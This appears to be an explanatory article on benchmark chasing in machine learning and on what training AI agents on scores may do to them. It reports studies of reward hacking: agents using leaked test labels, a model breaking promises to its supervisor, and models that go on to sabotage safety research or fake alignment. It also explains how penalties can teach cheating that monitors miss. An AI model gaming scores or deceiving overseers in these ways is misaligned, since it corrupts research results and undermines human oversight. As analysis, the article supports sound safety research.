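# Benchmark chasing in machine learning research and what it suggests about AI agents trained on scores

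## Benchmarks, leaderboards and research judgment

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples, unlike older programs that followed handwritten rules. Since the late 1980s, its researchers have compared their methods mainly on benchmarks, which are shared, fixed datasets or tasks, each with a metric. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is the state of the art, and a researcher who beats it has a good chance of publishing. Benchmark chasing is research aimed mainly at beating the state of the art, whether or not it explains anything. Critics within the field argue that this habit has distorted both what researchers found and what they learned about doing research.

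AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, now do some machine learning research. Developers give them scored tasks, meaning research or engineering tasks that a program grades with a number, and some developers also train agents on those scores. Benchmark chasing by human researchers is an imperfect precedent for what that training might do.

### One classifier and 10,000 test images

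CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. To train a program to name the class, a researcher gives it 50,000 of the images, called the training set, with their correct labels. The program adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that determine its answers) until its answers mostly match the labels. A program can do well on the training set by memorising it, so a high score there is weak evidence that it can classify new images. The researcher therefore measures accuracy on the other 10,000 images, called the test set. A program that labels 9,300 of them correctly has an accuracy of 93%.

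The researcher also has to choose how many layers the network should have, how fast its weights should change and how long to train it. To make these choices, the researcher sets aside perhaps 5,000 of the training images as a validation set, trains each variant on the remaining 45,000, and keeps the variant that does best on the 5,000. The researcher uses the test set only after that, because its examples are not meant to help build the method. If they play no part in building it, the standard error of the score is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 10,000), or about 0.26 percentage points, and the accuracy on new photographs of the same kind probably lies within about half a point of 93%. If the researcher looks at the test score, changes the program and looks again, the formula no longer justifies that range. The test images are then no longer held-out data, which means fresh examples that neither the researcher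 nor an agent got feedback on while working.

In practice, researchers use the same test set many times. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. He cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, each of which rests on many more unpublished evaluations.

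Datasets become benchmarks without a committee choosing them. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe an informal process in which a team picks a dataset because it is convenient, the team's method becomes well known, and later teams have to use the same data to compare their methods with it. Each new method then needs a baseline, an existing method to compare it with. Often there is also a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by benchmark score. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the justification for a new algorithm now depends largely on whether it outperforms the state of the art.

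### Where shared tests came from

Shared tests began as a way of checking other people's claims. Around 1960, several American laboratories were building programs to read handwriting, and each tested its program on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tested a method on these characters and got 19.6% accuracy, where its inventors, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported 78.4%. Bledsoe later trained the method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which Orr and Kang think is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

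Speech recognition adopted shared tests later, and under more pressure. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, published a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He complained that people in the field built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that their work produced no sure knowledge: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." The linguist Mark Liberman retells the story in his 2015 lecture *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*. After the letter, the US defence research agency DARPA funded one speech programme, judged it a failure and ended it in 1975. For about the next decade, there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation.

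Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed the programme that restored funding in the mid-1980s. Its organisers first published a detailed definition of the task. The standards agency NIST, a neutral party, wrote the scoring software and released it at the start, along with data for training and development. NIST held back the final test data for periodic evaluations, where participants had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to each other. This design addressed both of Pierce's complaints, since a neutral score made exaggeration harder and requiring participants to explain their methods was supposed to produce knowledge.

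Many researchers disliked being tested twice a year, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But the scoring was automatic and the code public, so the people who had objected were soon testing themselves every hour. Liberman calls this hill climbing, which means making a small change, checking whether the score improves, and repeating. Progress came mostly from many small gains, and researchers celebrated an improvement of 1%. Liberman counts 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing, none of which used a published dataset or a formal metric. At the field's main conference in 2010, all 274 presentations used published data and evaluation methods.

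Liberman admires the system, but veterans who are less happy with it agree with him about its history. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) write that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. They also worry that it led to a literature resembling one giant leaderboard, in which publication depends on numbers and little on anything else, "such as insight and explanation".

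Most people now associate benchmarks with a happier episode, the ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in sorting them into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that beat the previous best result by about nine percentage points when many researchers had dismissed such networks. Krizhevsky had helped assemble CIFAR-10 as a student and had worked on small images before moving to larger ones. Several of the network's design features each improved its accuracy by two points or less, so even this large gain came partly from patient tuning. Within a few years, deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took over the field. There is still disagreement about how much credit the benchmark deserves for that.

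### An agent that climbs the hill

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was by then working independently, used an agent to do the hill climbing, in a system he called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the entire set-up for training a small language model was 630 lines of Python. Karpathy gave the agent one file to edit and wrote a plain text file telling it what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop.

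In each round, the agent thinks of a change, such as a different learning rate (which sets the size of the steps in which weights change), and writes it into the file. It runs the training for a fixed time, about five minutes, then reads one number, the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training set. If the loss has fallen, the edited file becomes the baseline for the next round. If not, the agent restores the old file and tries something else.

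In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied those 20 to a larger model, which the agent had not worked on, and it trained 11% faster. This tested transfer, meaning whether a skill or result carries over to tasks, data or scales on which nobody had optimised it. The changes transferred as a group, but the result does not show how much each one contributed, and the larger model was still small by commercial laboratories' standards. Karpathy considered the improvements real but did not yet call them groundbreaking research.

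Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older techniques that search automatically for better model designs. The loop is much the same, but Kahn explains that the candidate changes come from a different source. AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas a language model can read papers, form a hypothesis, write arbitrary code and take earlier experiments into account. Karpathy thought the older methods were useless by comparison. He also thought that a swarm of agents could work this way on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

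Researchers have built collections of scored tasks to measure how well agents do this kind of work. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, is a small set of open-ended research engineering problems. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is larger and uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent gets the contest description and the data and has up to 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. A program grades the file and checks whether the score would have won a medal against the human entrants. In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview model with a purpose-built program around it, won a medal in 16.9% of contests. By February 2026, OpenAI's leaderboard for the benchmark had an entry at 61.3%. A higher entry, at 77.8%, is flagged because its developers acknowledged that their agent used leaked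 test labels.

Karpathy's agent in autoresearch read its score after every change, while an agent on MLE-bench doesn't see its test score as it works. It can check that its file has a valid format, but the checking tool returns no score, so the agent has to make its own validation set and the test examples stay held out until the end. Chan and colleagues took their human scores from Kaggle's private leaderboard, which ranks final entries on different data from the public leaderboard that contestants watch while they work. They chose the private one because they had found entries overfitted to the public ranking. This is called adaptive overfitting. Scores come out too high because people chose their methods using earlier feedback from the same test set.

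### Searching with a score and training on one

Karpathy's agent ended the two days with a record of past experiments and a better file, but its weights had not changed. An agent of this kind uses a score to guide its search, and how hard it searches depends a great deal on the scaffold, the ordinary software that prompts the model and runs its code. Chan and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o, in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of contests with AIDE, which repeatedly prompts the model to improve its score until time runs out. With two general-purpose scaffolds it won medals in 4.4% and 0.8%, and those runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, although the instructions asked for the full 24 hours. Much of an agent's apparent drive to raise its score can therefore come from the scaffold.

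The developers of a score-trained agent, by contrast, update its weights by reinforcement learning on scored tasks, which makes outputs that earned high scores more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, this way on 12 of the MLE-bench contests. After one to three days of training per contest, it beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked from prompts alone, by 22% on average. In a leaf-identification contest where lower scores are better, Qwen scored 0.884 with prompting alone and 0.124 after training, while Claude scored 0.436.

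The comparison favors the trained model. Yang and colleagues trained it separately for each contest, using its score on the test split as the reward, and then reported the best of 128 attempts on that same split. The prompted models had no such feedback. The experiment therefore shows that training on a score can raise that score substantially, even for a weak model. Testing whether the model got better at machine learning more generally would require held-out data and unfamiliar contests.

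Most agents run on commercial models whose makers do not disclose which scored tasks, if any, they used in training. If such an agent cuts corners to raise its score, it is therefore hard to tell whether the behavior comes from training or from the prompt and scaffold.

### The parts of research judgment

Raising a benchmark score is only part of what a good researcher can do. Research judgment is skill at choosing problems, predicting which ideas will work, designing experiments, interpreting results, and knowing when a question is answered. These abilities are separate, and practicing one does not necessarily improve the others.

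In autoresearch, most of the research judgment stayed with Karpathy. He chose the problem and designed the experiment, fixing the metric, the running time and the file that the agent could edit. The instruction file specified when to stop. Reading a result meant comparing two numbers, and nobody had to explain why a change had helped. The agent's job was to predict which ideas would work, but at five minutes a trial, an agent can be wrong 34 times out of 35 and still achieve an 11% gain. A researcher whose experiments each took a month could not work with that failure rate.

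Public benchmarks divide up research in a similar way. The benchmark's creators choose the problem and the measure of success, while the researchers who enter supply ideas and quickly find out whether the score changed. Entrants therefore get plenty of practice at developing and testing ideas, but little at choosing problems or deciding how to measure success.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites it among the standard objections to benchmarks, since a leaderboard puts competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. The Netflix Prize is a mild example. In 2006 the company, which then rented out DVDs, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its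 own system. Orr and Kang recount that the winners did so in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but that Netflix never put the result into service. The extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort, and the company had meanwhile moved into streaming, where it could see what people played and cared less about how they would rate it.

Nobody cheated in that case. It is worse when a person or an agent games the score, raising the number without achieving what it was meant to measure. People have done this on benchmarks, sometimes without noticing, and they have picked up other habits that improved their scores but not their research. Will agents trained on scores pick up the same habits?

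## How a score shapes researchers and how it shapes models

Scores change human research through selection, incentives and learning. Selection favors labs whose habits yield more publishable results, so those labs grow and others copy them. Incentives lead researchers to write what they know reviewers want. Learning changes researchers' intuition and sometimes what they care about. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights of an agent trained on scores, combines some of these effects in a single calculation.

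### Selection without cheating

Bad methods can spread through a field even if all its scientists are honest. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a simulation of 100 labs to show how this happens. They focused mainly on the behavioral and biomedical sciences, where studies test hypotheses and journals prefer positive results. In machine learning, the nearest equivalent of a positive result is a method that scores higher than the baseline.

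Each simulated lab has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents the rigor of its methods. Rigor takes time, so in each time step a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Nine in ten new hypotheses are false. A lab's power, W, is its probability of detecting a real effect, and its false-positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e). All labs begin with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which makes the false-positive rate 5%. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

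The formulas already show why carelessness pays. With power held at 0.8, they give these averages per 100 time steps:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many findings as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies, but its false findings outnumber its true ones by more than seven to one.

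Smaldino and McElreath simulated a population of labs for a million steps. After each step, the program drew ten labs at random and closed the oldest. It then drew ten again, and the one with the most accumulated credit for publications founded a new lab, which inherited its parent's methods with an occasional small random change. When the researchers fixed statistical power and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries rose, even though no lab ever cheated or decided to lower its standards.

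They then tried to stop the decline with replication, in which labs repeat published studies to check them. The conditions favored this check, since journals accepted every replication and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, though more slowly. Some careless labs always escape detection, and those labs have the longest publication lists. The program copies the best of ten labs rather than the average, so the next generation takes after the careless labs that escaped.

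Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found an error in the original code. Labs had kept replicating at their starting rate even after that rate had supposedly evolved. In the corrected version, replication grew until it made up nearly all research, because labs could always publish quick, sloppy replications. It then declined, and the false-positive rate rose to 0.67, the formula's value for the lowest possible effort. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a 2023 correction, but the main conclusion still held.

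A simulation can show that selection alone can ruin methods, but not how far it has done so in a real field. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the behavioral and social sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved over five decades despite complaints. That fits their account, though misunderstanding of statistics could also explain some of it. They expect methods to get worse wherever negative results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up output, and both conditions seem likely in machine learning. On the other hand, rerunning someone's code is usually cheaper than repeating a clinical trial, and many scientists' careers depend on more than the number of papers they publish.

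### Writing for reviewers

People also respond to rewards deliberately. In a 2018 workshop paper, *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues complained that machine learning culture "emphasizes wins", usually on benchmarks, and reminded readers that the goal of science is knowledge. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019) takes up the complaint and points to leaderboards that track progress to the fifth decimal place.

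Reviewers enforce this culture when they reject papers that do not beat the state of the art (SOTA). In a 2022 blog post, *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, the researcher Christopher Beckham describes such rejections as very common. He accepts high scores as an engineering goal, for example in a self-driving car's vision system. But he objects that reviewers dismiss papers with other merits, such as a careful comparison or a test of a hypothesis, while they accept records that may be statistical noise. In his example, a new method scores 95.09% and the old one 95.01%. On a test set the size of CIFAR-10's, the difference is eight images, and rerunning the experiment could reverse it.

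Beckham's evidence is his own experience, and he isn't sure how much of the sloppiness is deliberate. He writes that many authors seem either not to know how to evaluate a model properly, or to know but want to satisfy reviewers who don't. Authors who know better can change as soon as reviewers do, but those who learned bad habits from a successful supervisor think those habits are good practice and will probably teach them to their own students.

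### What feedback teaches

A researcher who runs thousands of experiments develops a feel for what will work. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust this kind of intuition. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting its errors, and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuition was good. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to be predictable and a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighting and medicine are fairly predictable, but long-term political events and individual stock prices are not, however confident the forecaster feels. Skilled intuition can develop despite some uncertainty, as in poker, where the best moves reliably improve players' odds even though they lose many hands.

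The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or biased (summarised in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who forecasts rain and soon finds out whether it fell. In a later paper, which Brooker recommends to engineers in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Hogarth and colleagues add that people learn in one setting and use what they learned in another. An environment is kind if the two settings match.

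By this standard a benchmark can be both a kind and a wicked learning environment. It shows quickly and clearly whether a change raised the score on these images, so a researcher can become good at predicting that. But this feedback is only valid for changes larger than the noise. On CIFAR-10, a researcher who draws a lesson from every 0.1-point gain is learning partly from chance. The benchmark gives no feedback about whether the method would work on other photographs, or why it works, but a researcher who has often been right about the score may still feel confident about those questions. This is a prediction from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since they did not study machine learning. Testing it would require checking researchers' forecasts against results on new data.

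Scores can also change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone with rich and subtle aims enters an institution that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason in terms of that version instead. A student might take up computer vision to understand how seeing works and five years later care mostly about gaining half a point of accuracy. Unlike a researcher who cynically writes for reviewers, someone whose values have been captured no longer notices the difference between the score and the understanding, and would keep chasing the score even if reviewers lost interest in it.

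### How a score changes a model's weights

For a given task x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. For a research agent, y includes all the code and commands that it writes during one attempt. A grading program then gives the attempt a score R(y), and the developers want weights that make the expected score, J, as high as possible. They usually cannot calculate directly how the score depends on the weights, because the grader is ordinary software. Policy gradient methods get around this with an identity:

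∇J = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the model's outputs. In practice, the model makes an attempt, the grader scores it, and the training software shifts the weights to make that attempt more likely, with a bigger shift for a higher score.

If all scores are positive, this pushes up good and bad attempts alike, and the estimate of the right direction is very noisy. Developers therefore subtract a reference score. In a popular method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model tries the same task several times, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of the group. It replaces the raw score with an advantage:

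Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists GRPO among the main methods for training models to reason.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to improve a classifier. Seven score 0.50 and one scores 0.58, so the mean is 0.51. The squared deviations are 0.0001 for each of the seven and 0.0049 for the eighth. They average 0.0007, so the standard deviation is about 0.026. The eighth attempt's advantage is 0.07 / 0.026, or about +2.65, and the other seven each get about −0.38.

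The eighth run may have used a better method, found a copy of the test labels and trained on them, or had a lucky seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights). Its advantage is +2.65 in every case because the formula uses only scores. The advantage also applies to the whole attempt, so the software reinforces a pointless line of code in the winning run along with the idea that made it win.

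The advantage also does not reflect the size of the improvement. If the eighth run had scored 0.501, its advantage would still have been +2.65, because the standard deviation would have shrunk in proportion. Some versions of the method do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage reflects the size of the gain, but still not its cause.

A lucky seed tends to stop helping once the rest of the code changes, so the effects of lucky seeds should roughly cancel out over thousands of runs. Leaked labels help every time, and so does a habit of trying many seeds and submitting the best result. More training therefore tends to remove the effects of luck and strengthen any shortcut that works reliably.

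### Training without a research community

In human science, selection among labs is separate from learning by individuals. A lab can lose out on grants while its members learn a great deal, and a few careful groups may survive for decades on the margins of a field. When developers train a model, it learns through selection among its attempts. The software compares eight attempts, and the same model then produces the next eight. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on the results of its research ideas, and the average result improved but the best one did not.

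A model can respond to incentives if it comes to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, much as an author writes for reviewers. Training does not require this, since the policy gradient works whether or not the model knows anything about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this behavior in checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained one duplicate of each checkpoint on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second duplicate on documents stating the reverse. They then gave each duplicate a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

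The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. On 14 other coding evaluations, the tendency to do what the grader rewarded also rose on average during training, though the amount varied. The prompt and the scaffold probably didn't cause the increase, since the checkpoints came from a single training run and faced the same tests. But the checkpoints had received no safety training, so the model that OpenAI released may have behaved differently.

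The formula also leaves out the risks a researcher takes by publishing a false improvement. A colleague may fail to reproduce it, other researchers may come to distrust its author, or an engineer may use the method in practice and find that it doesn't help. These corrections are slow and unreliable, but they can still affect the author years after the score. In ordinary training on scored tasks, by contrast, the episode ends after the grader runs once.

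Developers can add checks, such as a monitor that inspects each attempt and penalises gaming. The simulated labs suggest that occasional checks may not be enough, and the advantage formula can cancel the effect of a harsher penalty. Suppose that the eighth run cheated and the monitor caught it. Its advantage is −2.65 whether the developers score it 0 or −100, because it is the only outlier in its group either way. In this example, the monitor has to catch the cheating more than half of the time before training discourages it.

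Penalties can also teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Instead of penalising cheating that the monitor catches, their method confines the resulting changes in the model to a separate set of weights, which the developers delete after training. The deletion also removed some kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect. So far they have shown this only with small models and simple monitors.

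### Habits inherited from text

An agent can also pick up research habits before reinforcement learning, when developers pretrain the underlying model to predict enormous amounts of text, which typically includes machine learning papers. Researchers wrote many of those papers under benchmark pressure, describing the run that won and often leaving out the ones that failed. A model trained on them learns from published accounts of research rather than from the research process itself.

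*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a paper by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment which suggests that models can learn behavior as well as facts from text. Reward hacking is the field's usual term for gaming the score. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of the behavior. On tasks that encouraged cutting corners, the largest model gamed the score 4.7% of the time before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

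Further training, like that given to commercial models, removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. Weaker effects sometimes persisted, including a tendency to agree with the user's politics. The documents were far more concentrated than anything in ordinary pretraining, and they described an AI's conduct, whereas a machine learning paper shows what people did. Models could plausibly inherit benchmark chasing from papers, but this experiment does not demonstrate that they do.

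Examples of gaming seem to affect models more than descriptions of it do. Developers often train a new model on the recorded outputs of an older one, and some of those outputs may contain undetected cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that when 1% of such examples were contaminated, models learned to cheat, and the cheating came back during later reinforcement learning. This resembles Smaldino and McElreath's account of labs, in which a new lab inherits its parent lab's bad methods and selection then favors them.

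### Does learned gaming spread?

Several experiments show that a model that learns to exploit one faulty grader often misbehaves on other tasks too. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to game arithmetic puzzles also gamed unfamiliar programming problems, though less often when the problems were harder. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model on one kind of gaming could increase a quite different kind. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

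There is also evidence that models that learn to game a score behave worse in ways that earn no score. In an OpenAI experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of o3-mini that learned to game programming tests became more deceptive about its tool use during training, while a comparison model became less so. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a broader effect in models trained on programming tasks with known loopholes, taken from Anthropic's own production training. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the loopholes went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to do these things.

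Attempts to repeat the finding outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models. Most training runs produced gaming, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. One test casts the model as a trading assistant that can expand its influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. A small model did so in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. In the main prompted experiment, however, the largest model was little worse than a version that had never learned to game. Another 2026 study reports a negative result in its title, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*.

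Jose and Stastny, at Redwood Research, got a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail and only one that gamed the tests could pass. Only the models that learned to game became more misaligned, as measured by a combined set of tests.

They also tested inoculation prompting, a remedy from the Anthropic work in which a prompt during training tells the model that gaming the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to game, but in their experiment it ended up about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to. This is probably because a model that games tests against instructions also learns more generally to ignore what people want, while a model that has permission does not. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, and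 researchers at Anthropic caution that it is hard to choose an effective prompt in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

Giving permission earlier, through training documents, did not work. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of gaming, even when challenged. But once reinforcement learning had taught it to game, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, so its stated opinion of gaming was a poor guide to how learning to game would affect it.

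Inoculation prompting doesn't stop a research agent from producing false improvements. Jose and Stastny prevented both the gaming and its spread by repairing the loopholes before training, but developers can only repair the loopholes they know about. Even so, gaming may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could be the result of better graders, or of training that removed the habit or made it harder to detect.

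## What happens to a test set that is used again and again

Researchers have been tuning image classifiers against the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for more than 15 years. Adaptive overfitting by human researchers seems to have been small, although this much reuse could in theory have made the scores almost meaningless. Some of the reasons it stayed small may not apply to AI agents.

### Four hundred random answer sheets

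Suppose a researcher fixes k models in advance, then scores them all on the same n test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that any of the scores is far from the model's true accuracy:

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.4 percentage points for one model. (The range is narrower for a classifier near 93% accuracy, because its score varies less than the inequality's worst case.) For 1,000 models, ε is 2.3 points, and for a million it is 3.0. Testing many models therefore widens the range only a little, provided the researcher chose them all without seeing any test scores.

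*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows what can happen when a test set is reused. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject could submit 400 randomly filled answer sheets to a test with 10,000 yes/no questions. Their scores would scatter around 50%, typically by about half a percentage point. The attacker would then flip every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so a sheet with 49.6% would become one with 50.4%. The sheets would then score 50.4% on average.

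Finally, the attacker answers each question by majority vote among the 400 sheets. On average, 201.6 sheets are right on each question, compared with 200 by chance. The count varies by about ten from question to question, so this small surplus makes the majority right about 56% of the time. The attacker therefore scores 56% on the test but would still get 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt's attacker discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, which gives about 54.5%.

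If the attacker had fixed 400 sheets in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have limited the error to 2.2 points. The final sheet's error exceeds that limit because the attacker built the sheet from the scores of the others. With this kind of feedback, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), compared with only √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance. With 10,000 random sheets, the same attack would reach about 79%.

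*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attack resembles the common practice of combining models that happened to score well, even though researchers don't submit random answers.

### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell competitors less. The organizer of a contest chooses a step size, for example one percentage point, and runs an algorithm called the Ladder on each submission:

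1. Score the submission on the test set.
2. Compare this score with the best one published so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the best published score is 93%, a submission that scores 93.6% gets a reported score of 93%, and one that scores 94.2% gets 94%. An attacker with 400 random answer sheets would see a score near 50% for the first and perhaps one improvement after that. The attacker couldn't tell which of the other sheets were slightly better than chance, and so would have almost nothing to combine.

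The proof counts the models that a given competitor could submit. With steps of one point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, which limits how many different histories the competitor could see. The competitor's next model depends only on the history so far, so the number of possible models is also limited. Hoeffding's inequality holds again when that number replaces k. The resulting error grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n, so extra submissions add very little to it.

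This guarantee is too loose to be much use with 10,000 examples, but the algorithm does better in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 yes/no labels, on both an ordinary leaderboard and a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard quickly drifted from their true values, while the Ladder's stayed close, even when the researchers adapted the attack to the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own, so withholding scores did little harm, though the contest had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent.

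### New test images and Kaggle's private scores

To find out whether years of reuse had spoiled two famous benchmarks, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for them. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students followed the original labeling instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels. They then tested models from a decade of research:

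| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

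Every model did worse on the new images, and on ImageNet the drop in accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues argue that most of the drop is not adaptive overfitting, even though it looks that way. They divide each drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is how much higher a model scores on the old test set because researchers tuned it there. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images, for example if the new ones are harder. The rest is random sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images and so can't explain much.

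The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If the adaptivity gap were large, they should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet with 1.11. The rankings hardly changed. Fisher vectors, which predate the neural networks that took over ImageNet, lost about as much as the best network. Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that accuracy fell because the new test set was a little harder.

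These drops could still include a small adaptivity gap. Kaggle contests allow a cleaner measurement because Kaggle usually splits its test examples at random, using one part for the public scores and the other for the final private scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests.

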